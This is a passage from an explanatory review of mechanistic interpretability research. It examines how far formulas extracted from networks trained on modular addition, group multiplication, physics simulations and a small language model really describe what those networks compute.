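The pizza algorithm fails on the last pair because 6 and 12 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is also the centre, although their sum is 8. Zhong and colleagues used p = 59, which is odd, so no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores. A network can compensate by using several circles with different spacings, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer on another.

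The team compared two networks that both add correctly. Model B is a standard one-layer transformer, and Model A is the same except that its attention is constant and gives both input numbers, a and b, equal weight. They deleted all but one circle from each network's embeddings, the vectors that represent the input numbers. Model A then got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b. With one circle left, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in Model A's logits and the clock formula about 75%.

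A researcher considering only the clock formula might have been fairly satisfied with 75%. The false formula fits well because it shares a factor with the true one. If a network's logits followed the pizza formula exactly, a clock formula with the best choice of scale would still explain 8/π², or 81%, of their variance. By this calculation, the 95% that Nanda and colleagues reported is too high for a network that uses only the pizza formula. Their ablations are less informative on this point, because cutting a pizza network's logits down to the waves in a + b would turn them into clock logits, which would strengthen the logits for its weakest input pairs and probably lower its loss too.

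Zhong and colleagues also developed two measures that need no deletion. The first uses gradients, which measure how much a small change to an embedding changes a logit. In the clock formula, the effect of changing a's embedding depends on where b is, and vice versa, so the two gradients generally differ. If a network uses only the midpoint of the two embeddings, the same small change to either one has the same effect, so the gradients match. The average similarity of the two gradients was 0.99 in Model A and 0.33 in Model B, where 1 means identical directions.

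The other measure is the variation in the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b, as a fraction of its variation over all pairs. The pizza formula predicts a low value and the clock formula a high one. The value was 0.17 in Model A and 0.85 in Model B. If the measures conflict, Zhong and colleagues rule out the clock when the gradients are identical, and use dependence on a − b to identify the pizza. This is sensible because a network with constant attention will have similar gradients for both numbers almost regardless of what it computes.

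Networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza to the clock as the strength of attention increased from one design's level to the other's. Wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Zhong and colleagues also think some networks are hybrids that use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the number of frequencies also depends on the design, with one-layer MLPs trained on this task using every available frequency and one-layer transformers using far fewer.

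Both formulas apply only if the network places numbers on circles. In Zhong and colleagues' main experiments, only 34% of the one-layer transformers met their criterion for this, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Other networks placed the numbers on lines or more complicated curves, and the team left the algorithms of those networks for later study. A researcher can therefore use the measures to tell the clock from the pizza, but first has to check that the network is likely to be using one of them.

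### Matrices or cosets?

Modular addition is a simple example of a group. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements, an element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element. The permutations of five objects form a group of 120 elements. Combining two permutations means carrying out one after the other, and unlike in addition, the order can change the result.

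Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the cosine formula to groups such as this one. Their account uses representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to every element so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements, which means that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). They proposed that a network with one hidden layer stores the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer z by

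trace of ρ(x)ρ(y)ρ(z⁻¹)

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and this trace is highest when c is the right answer. For modular addition, ρ(a) is a rotation by the angle wa. A rotation by an angle θ has trace 2cos θ, so the formula becomes 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the clock formula.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and reached a different conclusion. Their account starts from subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the group. Combining every element of a subgroup with one fixed element gives a coset. For example, the even permutations, which take an even number of swaps, form a subgroup with two cosets, the even permutations and the odd ones. Combining two permutations gives an even one if both are even or both are odd, and an odd one otherwise.

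One neuron can do part of this calculation. Suppose it receives +1 when the left permutation is even and −1 when it is odd, and receives the opposite values from the right permutation. It adds the two and applies ReLU:

| Left | Right | Sum | After ReLU | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 0 | 0 | Even |
| Odd | Odd | 0 | 0 | Even |
| Even | Odd | 2 | 2 | Odd |
| Odd | Even | −2 | 0 | Odd |

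If the neuron is active, the product must be odd. If it's inactive, the product could be odd or even, because ReLU turns both −2 and 0 into 0. A second neuron with all the signs reversed is active exactly when the first neuron's value before ReLU is −2, so the two together identify whether any product is odd or even. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two neurons for this purpose.

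The sign only narrows the 120 possible answers to 60. To narrow them further, the network uses subgroups that leave one place unchanged. Suppose the right permutation, which acts first, moves the object in place 5 to place i, and the left permutation moves the object in place j to place 1. The product then moves the object in place 5 to place 1 exactly when i = j. The left permutations with the same j form a coset, and so do the right permutations with the same i. In Stander and colleagues' example, a neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from the left permutation as j goes from 1 to 5, and −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 from the right one as i goes from 1 to 5. The sum is 2(i − j), which is zero only if i = j. An active neuron therefore rules out every permutation that moves the object in place 5 to place 1. There are 25 such pairs of starting and ending places, and knowing which pairs occur in a permutation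 identifies it.

The team looked for this pattern by searching all 156 subgroups of the five-object group for the one whose cosets best explained each neuron's inputs. They scored each fit by dividing the sum of the variances within the cosets by the total variance, so a score near zero means the neuron receives a nearly constant value within each coset. Across 128 networks for five objects and 100 for six, more than 99.2% of neurons scored below 1, and most of those scored below one in a million.

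Deleting the neurons that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks, but deleting so few neurons isn't a very demanding test. When the threshold was lowered to 0.00001, the median network lost 24 of its 128 neurons and still got every product right.

Stander and colleagues list four lines of evidence that Chughtai and colleagues gave for the matrix account. The logits correlate with the trace formula, the input and output weights hold the matrices, the hidden neurons compute the matrix product, and ablations show that these parts are responsible for most of the performance. Stander and colleagues accept the correlation but explain it differently. For the most familiar representation of the five-object group, the trace equals the number of places where the candidate and the right answer agree, minus 1. A network that counts shared cosets also counts those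 places. Both accounts therefore predict the correlation, so measuring it cannot decide between them.

They consider the ablations equally compatible with cosets. Apart from the simple even/odd case, they found no evidence that the weights store the matrices or that the neurons multiply them. They also found that the output weights of neurons tied to the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81. For neurons tied only to related subgroups, which often share a representation, the average was about zero. This difference, which the matrix account doesn't predict, suggests that the network treats cosets as units.

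### What the causal tests showed

Because this evidence was mostly observational, Stander and colleagues designed interventions to test predictions of the coset account. Swapping the left and right embeddings should severely hurt performance, because they hold different kinds of coset. Reversing the sign of both should not hurt performance, because a sum of zero stays zero, but reversing only one should prevent the cancellation. Replacing ReLU with an absolute value should improve performance, because a single neuron would then respond to every product outside its coset. Many neurons must receive exactly zero, so noise that pushes their inputs upwards should hurt performance more than noise that pushes them downwards.

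All of these predictions came true. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then ran the same tests on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing just zero, so the networks can't be using the coset algorithm. The table gives the mean accuracy over 128 runs in each study.

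| Change to the network | Permutations of five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of the left only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of the right only | 0% | 0% |
| Absolute value in place of ReLU | 100% | 99.88% |
| Small noise with average 0 | 99.99% | 99.51% |
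| Larger noise with average 0 | 97.8% | 76.90% |
| Larger noise with average 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Larger noise with average −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The changes go in the same direction in both columns. Their sizes are not comparable, because Wu and colleagues trained their networks for fewer steps, which left them with a higher loss before the interventions, but the coset account predicted only the directions.

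The absolute-value test matters most here, because Stander and colleagues had called its result "a very strange property" that the matrix account does not predict. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the loss of their networks from about 0.000002 to less than a trillionth. Wu and colleagues explain this without cosets. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and in these networks the x/2 parts sum to zero across neurons. Switching to |x| therefore roughly doubles all the logits, which makes an accurate network more confident and reduces its loss. On addition modulo 53, the switch reduced the loss from 0.0711 to 0.0045.

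Wu and colleagues conclude that interventions can provide strong evidence against an explanation in this setting but only weaker evidence for it. If reversing both signs had ruined the network's accuracy, that would have been strong evidence against the coset account. The limitation comes partly from the choice of tests, most of which check only whether accuracy collapses or survives. The clock and pizza formulas were easier to tell apart because each gives a number for every pair of inputs.

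### Why both accounts were incomplete

Wu and colleagues found that the individual neurons have the properties that both earlier teams reported. Their values are combinations of the entries of one representation's matrices, and they are nearly constant on cosets. Neither account explains how the neurons work together. The matrix account doesn't explain how ReLU neurons could multiply matrices. The coset account requires a neuron's two inputs to cancel on the right coset, but it doesn't specify their sum elsewhere. If the sum were also close to zero for many other products, the network would often be wrong. The coset account also doesn't determine the output weights, and it omits the bias, a fixed amount that these networks add to each logit.

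The missing structure is easiest to see in the example with five places. The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 can be called a₁ to a₅, so that the neuron computes ReLU(aⱼ − aᵢ). Wu and colleagues found that all the neurons in a circuit share the same values, and that there is one neuron, or a group acting as one, for each of the 25 pairs of places. When a neuron is active, it lowers the score of every permutation that makes its particular move. Adding up all 25 and leaving out a constant gives

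score(z) = −Σ ReLU(a at place π(i) − a at place i), with π = x⁻¹zy⁻¹

where the sum runs over the five places. If z is the right answer, π leaves everything in place and the score is 0. Every other permutation scores below zero. For example, a candidate for which π swaps places 1 and 2 scores −2, and one for which it swaps places 1 and 5 scores −8.

In general, the circuit uses a set of vectors that the representation's matrices permute. For the group of permutations of five objects, these can be five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. A neuron's input depends on which point a permutation sends to which, so it is constant on cosets, and it is also built from the matrix entries. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input has this form if and only if it has both properties that the earlier teams had found. Measuring only how single neurons depend on their inputs therefore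 could not have decided between the matrix and coset explanations.

The new account explains why networks learn one of the five-object group's two four-by-four representations much more often than the other, which had puzzled the earlier researchers. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so a complete circuit takes at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. Across all the representations, the smaller this set is, the more often networks learn the representation.

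The formulas also score wrong answers differently, although they give the same final answer, as with the clock and the pizza. Under the trace formula, a candidate one swap away from the right answer always scores lower than it by the same amount, whichever places are swapped. In the circuit above, the gap ranges from 2 to 8. A real network adds several circuits together, which could blur this difference.

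### From an explanation to a guaranteed accuracy

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. If an explanation is right, it should provide a shortcut for computing the network's accuracy. They wrote a program that takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns the guaranteed minimum. This minimum holds even if the explanation is false, because a false explanation only lowers it.

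The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates the margin by which the right answer beats the best wrong one in that network. The score above depends only on π, so the margin is the same for every pair of inputs and the program calculates it only once. The program then uses the differences between the real and idealised weights to limit how far the real logits can deviate from the ideal ones. If the margin is 10 and the deviation can reduce it by at most 6 for a given pair, the real network must get that pair right. If the deviation could reduce it by 12, there is no guarantee for that pair. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of pairs that pass.

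They trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. On all 14,400 pairs of inputs, the networks' mean accuracy was essentially 100%. Running every pair took an average of 2.20 seconds per network, while the program took 0.75 seconds. The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, and the mean guaranteed accuracy was 50.4%.

That mean combines two different groups of networks. The guarantee was close to 100% for roughly half of them and zero for most of the others. The team inspected the networks and found that 45 did not fit the explanation. In some, the neurons did not share the same values of a, and in others, some of the pairs were missing. Among the 55 networks that did fit, the mean guarantee was 91.7%. The team therefore claims to understand only about half of the networks it trained, even though all of them had the neuron-level properties that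 the earlier teams had treated as the explanation.

A similar program based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network. This shows the coset account is too loose to support a proof of this kind, but doesn't show that it is false. Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst about everything the account leaves open, and they acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

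A proof of this kind covers every input, whereas an intervention study usually tests a sample. It also checks that the explanation accounts for nearly all of the relevant weights, which the causal tests in the table did not do. But it doesn't show that the explanation is unique, since a different explanation might also give a tight guarantee. Such a proof would be much harder for a language model, because the inputs are too varied to enumerate and no researcher has a complete description of the weights.

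### Can interventions single out one explanation?

Interventions can rule out a formula when its rivals predict a different result, but they can't show that no other formula would have passed. More experiments may not solve this. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that mechanistic explanations are not identifiable, meaning that the evidence does not determine a single explanation. They write that one circuit can support several algorithms and one algorithm can correspond to several circuits.

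Two formulas that fit the same network don't always conflict. A researcher can describe a network neuron by neuron, as a few larger steps, or as a single step from input to output, and all three descriptions can be correct. Sun and Toneva therefore treat an explanation as relative to a chosen level of detail. How the researcher matches an algorithm's variables to activations also matters, because almost any algorithm can fit if the matching is unrestricted.

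They respond by defining two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, the clock and pizza algorithms differ in their steps, because a network can multiply coordinates without computing a midpoint. They are equivalent when described only as "add the numbers and take the remainder".

Sun and Toneva also developed a test of whether two networks share an explanation, which works even if nobody knows what the explanation is. They make variants of each network by altering components that play no part in the task. They then measure how similar two networks are by how well a linear map converts one's activations into the other's. If a network is no more similar to its own variants than to the other network, the score is near 1 and the two probably share an explanation. If it is always more similar to its own variants, the score is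 0.

Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and pairs that combined a sorting and a counting algorithm scored 0.01, even though all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. They also tested language models on completing a sentence with the right person's name, a task for which earlier studies had found different circuits in the GPT-2 and Pythia families. The average score was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only suggest a possible reason.

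The test compares networks, not formulas, so it cannot determine which of two formulas describes a given network. A researcher could come closer to an answer by building a separate network to implement each formula and comparing the trained network with both. For the clock and pizza algorithms, the comparison would have to include the layers after the embeddings, because both algorithms use the same circular embeddings.

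## Do networks trained on physics compute with the laws read out of them?

Some networks trained on physics do compute, approximately, with the laws read out of them, but the best examples are networks designed so that one component must handle the forces between particles. Physics is convenient for these tests because the researcher writes the simulation and so knows the true law. Knowing the law also makes it easy to mistake a match with it for an explanation of the network. Researchers can sometimes read several different methods out of the same network.

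*How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) provides the clearest case, studying transformers that predict the motion of a spring. Two of the three researchers later fitted the number helix to language models.

### A simpler task with one hidden number

Kantamneni and colleagues first developed their tests on an easier problem. A transformer reads pairs of numbers x and y, where y = wx, then a final x, and must predict the matching y. The multiplier w lies between −0.75 and 0.75, changes from sequence to sequence, and never appears in the input. They trained 25 small transformers on this task, each with one to five layers and vectors of 2 to 32 entries.

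Given one pair (x₁, y₁) and a new x₂, a network could solve the problem by computing w = y₁/x₁ and multiplying by x₂. It could also do so without computing w, by multiplying y₁ by x₂/x₁. Probes often found w in the larger networks but often failed to find it in the smaller ones.

The study proposes four criteria for deciding whether a network uses a method that involves a particular internal quantity:

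1. A probe can read the quantity from the activations.
2. Performance improves where the quantity is easier to read.
3. The quantity explains almost all the variance of some activation vector.
4. Changing the quantity inside the network changes the output as the method predicts.

The first two should hold if the network uses the method, but they don't prove that it does. According to the study, the other two hold "if and only if" the network uses the method.

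To apply the intervention criterion, they fitted a linear map from w and w² to the activations, used it to compute the activations for w = 0.5, and wrote these into every run. If the network multiplies by w, its answer divided by the final x should then be 0.5, whatever the earlier pairs were. This worked in 4 of the 25 networks, worked partly in 5 and failed in 16. In networks that seemed to store w², the answers included multipliers of both 0.5 and −0.5, as expected, since both have the same square.

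The 16 failures are as hard to interpret as any failed patch, and some of these networks may simply use the other ratio.

### Three methods for predicting a spring

For the main experiment, the networks read positions x and velocities v of a frictionless spring at equal time steps and predicted the next pair. The spring's frequency ω and the time step Δt varied between sequences. Writing θ for ωΔt, the exact answer is

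next x = x cos θ + (v/ω) sin θ

next v = v cos θ − ωx sin θ

Kantamneni and colleagues considered three ways to compute this. The matrix exponential method multiplies x and v by the four coefficients in these equations, and is exact. The Taylor method replaces the sines and cosines with powers of θ. For example, to third order, cos θ becomes 1 − θ²/2. The linear multistep method multiplies several earlier positions and velocities, and their rates of change, by fixed weights and adds the results.

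Both approximations are accurate only for short steps. At θ = 0.1 the Taylor value for cos θ is right to five decimal places, but half a period ahead, where θ = π, it gives −3.9 instead of −1. The training data included steps of up to a full period, so there was reason to expect the exact method before anyone examined the activations.

Each method has its own characteristic matrix, built from ω and Δt, and the researchers looked for all three matrices in 25 networks.

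| Measure | Linear multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best R² for reading the matrix | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between readability and performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of activation variance explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of networks that beat guessing after patching | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

A researcher who had considered only the multistep method would have found its matrix in the activations, and found that better networks encoded it better. These results would have looked like good evidence that the networks used the multistep method, even though they did not.

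The patching experiment replaced an activation vector with the value predicted from one of the matrices. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 networks still did better than guessing, compared with 11 for each of the other matrices, and the errors were about ten times smaller. In a second experiment, on two networks, the researchers changed Δt by a random factor, recomputed the matrices, and checked whether the output matched a spring observed at the new interval. They chose one of the networks because the multistep and Taylor matrices explained its activations best. The matrix exponential gave the best results in both networks.

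Kantamneni and colleagues also built artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone and ran the same analysis on them. The other two matrices could be read from these activations about as well as from those of the real networks, and they explained about as much variance. We would therefore expect to find those two matrices even if the networks used only the matrix exponential. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the networks probably use the matrix exponential, but do not rule out that the networks also use other methods.

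### Does passing the criteria prove that the network uses the method?

"If and only if" is too strong for both criteria. Explaining variance involves no intervention, so a quantity could pass by accounting for a whole activation vector even if no later layer used it, like the noisy copy in the earlier example. A quantity that the network does use would fail if it accounted for little of any vector's variance. In GPT-J, the variation that mattered most for addition was not simply the largest.

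The spring results are a problem for the intervention criterion. Patching in the multistep or Taylor matrix left 11 networks performing better than guessing, even though the researchers suspect that the networks use neither method. This is partly because the criterion only requires a network to beat guessing. Regressing observed changes on predicted changes would have been a stricter test.

A more basic difficulty is that each of the three matrices determines the other two, except at special values of θ. All three are functions of ω and Δt, so changing Δt changes them together. The methods scored differently because the researchers used a linear map from each matrix to the activations, and the map from the matrix exponential worked best. This is good evidence that the networks store something close to cos θ and sin θ in a form that later layers use, but weaker evidence that those layers multiply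 the latest position and velocity by these values.

For example, a frictionless spring also obeys

next x = 2 cos θ · x − previous x

and the same rule holds for velocity. This rule is exact, needs only cos θ, and was not among the three candidates. To separate it from the matrix exponential, a researcher could raise cos θ by 0.1 inside the network while holding the sine terms fixed, which no real spring allows. The matrix exponential predicts that the next position will change by 0.1x, and the two-step rule predicts 0.2x.

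The evidence was much weaker for springs with friction. The best R² for reading a method's matrix from the activations fell to 0.54 for the matrix exponential and 0.51 for the multistep method, and all three matrices together explained less than a quarter of the variance in the activations. Kantamneni and colleagues report no intervention scores for this case. The time steps were at most a thirteenth of a period, which makes the approximate methods more competitive with the matrix exponential. They suggest that the networks may use a method other than these three.

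### Networks built to keep forces separate

Graph networks make the problem easier because their design limits what each component can compute. Cranmer and colleagues give an argument for why the messages in their particle simulations should contain forces. Call the component that turns the summed messages into an acceleration N, and ignore mass. If the network predicts perfectly with one neighbour, N(e₁) = f₁, where e₁ is the message and f₁ the force. If it also predicts perfectly with two, then

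N(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂ = N(e₁) + N(e₂)

so N must be linear in the messages. When a message has as many entries as the force, N can be inverted, and the message has to be a linear transformation of the force. When a message has 100 entries and the force has two, N ignores 98 dimensions, and the messages can contain anything there.

The experiments mostly support this. Cranmer and colleagues tried to recover eight force laws by symbolic regression, four in two dimensions and four in three. Tan and colleagues repeated the two-dimensional work with SymTorch, trying to recover a law from each of two message entries in four systems. They also added a method that starts with 100 entries and prunes the least variable ones during training.

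| Treatment of the messages | Laws recovered in 2020 | Message entries recovered in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 entries, no restriction | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| As many entries as the force | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Penalty on large messages | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Penalty on departing from a standard normal distribution | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Pruning | not tried | 8 of 8 |

In the 2026 column, a formula counts as recovered if it has the right form, even if one axis is missing or there is a small extra constant.

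Predictive accuracy does not show whether a network's messages match the forces. For a force proportional to 1/r in two dimensions, the unrestricted network of Cranmer and colleagues had a test error of 0.077, and the network with two-entry messages had 0.069. Yet a linear combination of the true force components explained none of the variance in the first network's messages and all of it in the second's. A much less accurate network can also have messages of the right form. In SymTorch's spring simulation, the network trained with the normal-distribution penalty had an error of 7.29, compared with 0.16 for the two-entry network, but symbolic regression still found the right form in both message entries of the network trained with the penalty.

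Tan and colleagues point out that the message component could compute a force, which N divides by the receiver's mass, or it could compute the acceleration directly. Both give the same predictions, so a successfully recovered law could describe either quantity. Two of the recovered laws contain the mass of the particle that sends the message but not the mass of the one that receives it, which suggests that these networks compute the acceleration.

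A variant that computes energy shows how a formula can include terms the network never uses. Here Cranmer and colleagues had the network add up an energy for each pair of particles and obtained the motion from the derivatives of the total. For charged particles, the extracted formula was

energy ≈ 0.0019 q₁q₂/r − 0.0112 − 0.00143 q₁ − 0.00112 q₁q₂

where q₁ and q₂ are the charges. Only the first term depends on position, so only that term affects the motion. The others may describe the component's output accurately, but removing them would not change a single prediction.

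In these networks, particles can influence one another only through messages, so the architecture already provides some of the evidence that an intervention would. A researcher can also feed the message component any pair of particles, for instance by doubling the sender's mass without moving it. But the components are ReLU networks, which compute piecewise linear functions, so none of them literally multiplies a mass by a displacement and divides by r³. At best, the formula describes the function that the component approximates.

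### When the equations predict better than the network

Tan and colleagues also extracted equations from a network trained on the Lorenz system, three equations for a point that moves chaotically around two lobes, so that small differences in its position grow rapidly. They turned the three coordinates into ten with a random linear map. The network compressed the ten numbers back to three with a linear encoder, predicted how fast the three were changing with a small ReLU network, and converted the result back to ten. Symbolic regression then replaced the ReLU network with three equations.

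On a later stretch of the trajectory used for training, the original network had a mean squared error of 8.18 and the version with equations had 15.65. The quantity being predicted had a variance of 8,631, so both were accurate. Across 200 new trajectories with random starting points, the version with equations had a much lower average error than the original network.

As with the dark-matter formula that predicted the withheld halos better than its own network did, this is evidence that the equations describe the system well, but evidence against them as a description of the network. On the original trajectory, the equations and the network have root-mean-square errors of about 2.9 and 4.0 between them, so their predictions must differ by between 1.1 and 6.8, compared with a typical size of 93 for the quantity itself. The equations therefore describe the network fairly closely on that trajectory,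 within about 7%, but not on the new ones.

The likely reason is that the search was restricted to polynomials, a constraint the network lacked. Tan and colleagues allowed only addition, subtraction and multiplication, which are all that the Lorenz equations need. Outside the region it learned, a ReLU network continues in a straight line, while a polynomial keeps curving, as the true system does. The team suggests that the network learned piecewise rules that fit one trajectory and fail on others.

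The extracted equations also differ slightly from the Lorenz equations. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the network's arbitrary coordinates. But two of the extracted equations contain cubic terms, and a linear change of coordinates can't produce these from the Lorenz equations, whose highest-order terms are quadratic. The cubic terms must come from the network's errors or from the regression. Comparing the equations with the network's output where each term is largest would help to show which.

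### An orbit predictor without a stable law

The results were very different for a general-purpose transformer. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It read only the coordinates of the sun and planets and predicted the next ones with an R² above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to reach here because planets move little between observations. Repeating the last position would explain about 99.8% of the variance around each orbit's average position. The transformer's squared error when predicting one step ahead was still thousands of times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

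Vafa and colleagues then trained the model further to predict the force between a planet and its sun, and used PySR to express the predicted force in terms of the two masses and the distance. They did this for five samples of data and got five different laws, including

force ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

force ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Three of the five formulas did not contain the distance. As a control, the same regression was run on the predictions of a simple model with access to the true masses, positions and velocities. The regression recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so it was capable of finding the law.

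Their conclusion that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample goes further than the evidence. According to the paper's appendix, the five samples were drawn at random from one test set, and a single trained model made all the predictions. A fixed model computes one function. If no short formula fits that function well, PySR will select among poor candidates, and a new sample can easily change which one it returns. The network therefore need not contain five laws, although the instability does show that none of the five formulas is a trustworthy description of it.

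The force test may also have been harder than it looks. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so it is almost impossible to infer that mass from the planet's coordinates. But the force is proportional to the planet's mass, which varied by a factor of ten thousand in these simulations. A network that computed every planet's acceleration perfectly would still lack the mass it needs to calculate the force. The control model received the mass directly. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two correct forces from each test system in the extra training. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, which are easier to infer from the bodies' movements. The regression still returned a wrong law, m₁/eʳ.

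In a separate test that did not depend on forces, the model was trained further on 100 small datasets whose answers were linear functions of the masses, positions and velocities. It often failed to give similar answers for orbits in similar states. This is better evidence that the model does not organise what it has learned around Newton's variables, though it concerns how the model adapts to new tasks rather than how it predicts orbits.

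Tan and colleagues contrast this result with those from the graph networks and argue that without a suitable architecture, a network can spread one function over several components. That is plausible, but the two cases differ in other ways. The graph networks received the masses as inputs and learned to predict accelerations, which are much closer to forces than future coordinates are. The comparison within the 2020 study is better controlled because its networks had the same inputs and target. Reducing the messages to the same number of dimensions as the force raised the number of recovered laws from none to eight.

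The formulas that Vafa and colleagues report all describe the model's outputs after further training, so they don't show what the original orbit predictor computes. To test that, researchers would need to find where the network represents a planet's distance from the sun, change the represented distance, and measure how the predicted path bends. If the network uses the inverse-square law, increasing the represented distance by 10% should reduce the acceleration towards the sun by about 17%.

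## Can a formula replace part of a model and predict the effect of an edit?

Equations can replace a few layers of a language model with a modest loss of performance, and simple formulas can predict the results of some edits to its activations. Both are easier to achieve than they look. The best formulas from physics networks described components with a handful of inputs, whereas a single layer of a language model takes in more than a thousand numbers. Researchers therefore have to simplify the layer before fitting a formula to it, and most available tests check only whether the model's output stays about the same.

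### Replacing layers with equations

Tan and colleagues replaced MLP layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, mainly to make it run faster. Each of its 28 MLPs turns a vector of 1,536 numbers into another of the same length. The team used PCA to reduce a layer's input to 32 directions and its output to 8. They then ran PySR on 6,000 recorded examples to search for an equation for each output direction.

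They measured the damage by the rise in perplexity, which is

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the correct next token)

The intact model had a perplexity of 10.79 on the test text. For comparison, a model that always assigned equal probability to ten tokens would have a perplexity of 10. One control skipped the MLPs. Another kept the original MLPs but compressed their inputs and outputs to the same 32 and 8 directions. The table gives the rise in perplexity.

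| Layers replaced | Equations | Compression only | MLP skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 |
| 2 | 0.973 | 1.004 | 1.289 |
| 3 | 1.651 | 1.653 | 2.249 |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 |

With a budget of 3 points of perplexity, four layers can go, which makes the model 9.8% faster.

Tan and colleagues say of the first two columns that the equations do less damage than compression alone at every number of layers, and that the two do nearly the same damage at most of them. The damage is nearly the same only up to three layers, where the equations' lead is never more than 0.031. From four layers on, the equations do clearly less damage, and at ten they do a third as much as compression alone. So compression explains nearly all the damage when the team replaces a few layers, as they conclude, but the claim that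 the two do nearly the same damage is wrong for most of the range they tested.

The choice of layers probably helped the equations. The team ranked the layers by how much perplexity rose when equations replaced each one, then added them in that order, starting with the smallest rise. In layer 13, the fourth on the list, the equations raised perplexity on the validation text by 0.455, while compression alone raised it by 0.666. Across all 28 layers, tested one at a time, the equations did better than compression alone in 14 and worse in 14. In layer 1 they raised perplexity by 1,982, compared with 4.8 for compression alone.

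If the equations exactly reproduced the MLP's response to the compressed input, the two columns would be identical, so a gap in either direction means that the equations compute something else. Outperforming the compressed MLP is therefore not a sign of accuracy, just as it wasn't when the dark-matter formula and the Lorenz equations outperformed their networks. One possible reason for the equations' lead is that compressed inputs are unlike those the MLP was trained on, so its responses to them may be erratic.

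### Why a small loss proves little

Replacing one MLP layer with the equations degrades the model's performance by 0.444, compared with 0.565 for removing the layer. The equations therefore recover only about a fifth of the layer's contribution. A constant equal to the layer's average output might also recover some of it, and a linear map from the same 32 directions might recover more. The comparison included neither, so it can't show how much of the recovery depends on these particular equations.

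Choosing low-impact layers makes this worse. If the model hardly needs a layer, even a badly wrong replacement can't do much harm. Kantamneni and Tegmark's test of formulas for neurons in GPT-J was harder in this respect, because the model needed those neurons for addition.

An average can also hide serious errors. Suppose the equations leave the probability of the correct token unchanged in 99 predictions out of 100 but divide it by 55 in the other. The average log probability then falls by 0.04, and perplexity rises from 10.79 to about 11.23, almost exactly the rise the team measured. Perplexity would rise by the same amount if the log probability of every correct token fell by 0.04. To trust the equations, a reader would need to see the errors on individual tokens, particularly those for which the original MLP matters most.

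### Checking each step

One remedy is to compare the formula with the network at every step as well as at the end. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose axioms for doing this, borrowing from a branch of computer science that analyses programs by approximating them. They treat an interpretation as a short program with one step for each part of the network. The network works with vectors and the program with symbols, so the researcher must supply two translations at each step. One turns activations into symbols, and the other turns symbols into activations. Four axioms then require the following:

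- **Prefix equivalence:** after the network and the program have both run from the input up to a given step, the network's translated activations match the program's symbols.
- **Component equivalence:** if the program's step starts from the network's own translated activations, its result matches what the network produces at that step.
- **Prefix replaceability:** if the program does everything up to a given step and the network finishes the job, the final answer doesn't change.
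- **Component replaceability:** if the program does only that one step and the network does the rest, the final answer doesn't change.

The two prefix axioms are included because errors can accumulate across steps. Five steps that each fail on 2% of inputs could together fail on 10%. Each axiom has an error, ε, which is the share of inputs on which it fails. Palumbo and colleagues report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for ε, so the reported value is slightly above zero even when an axiom never fails on their test set.

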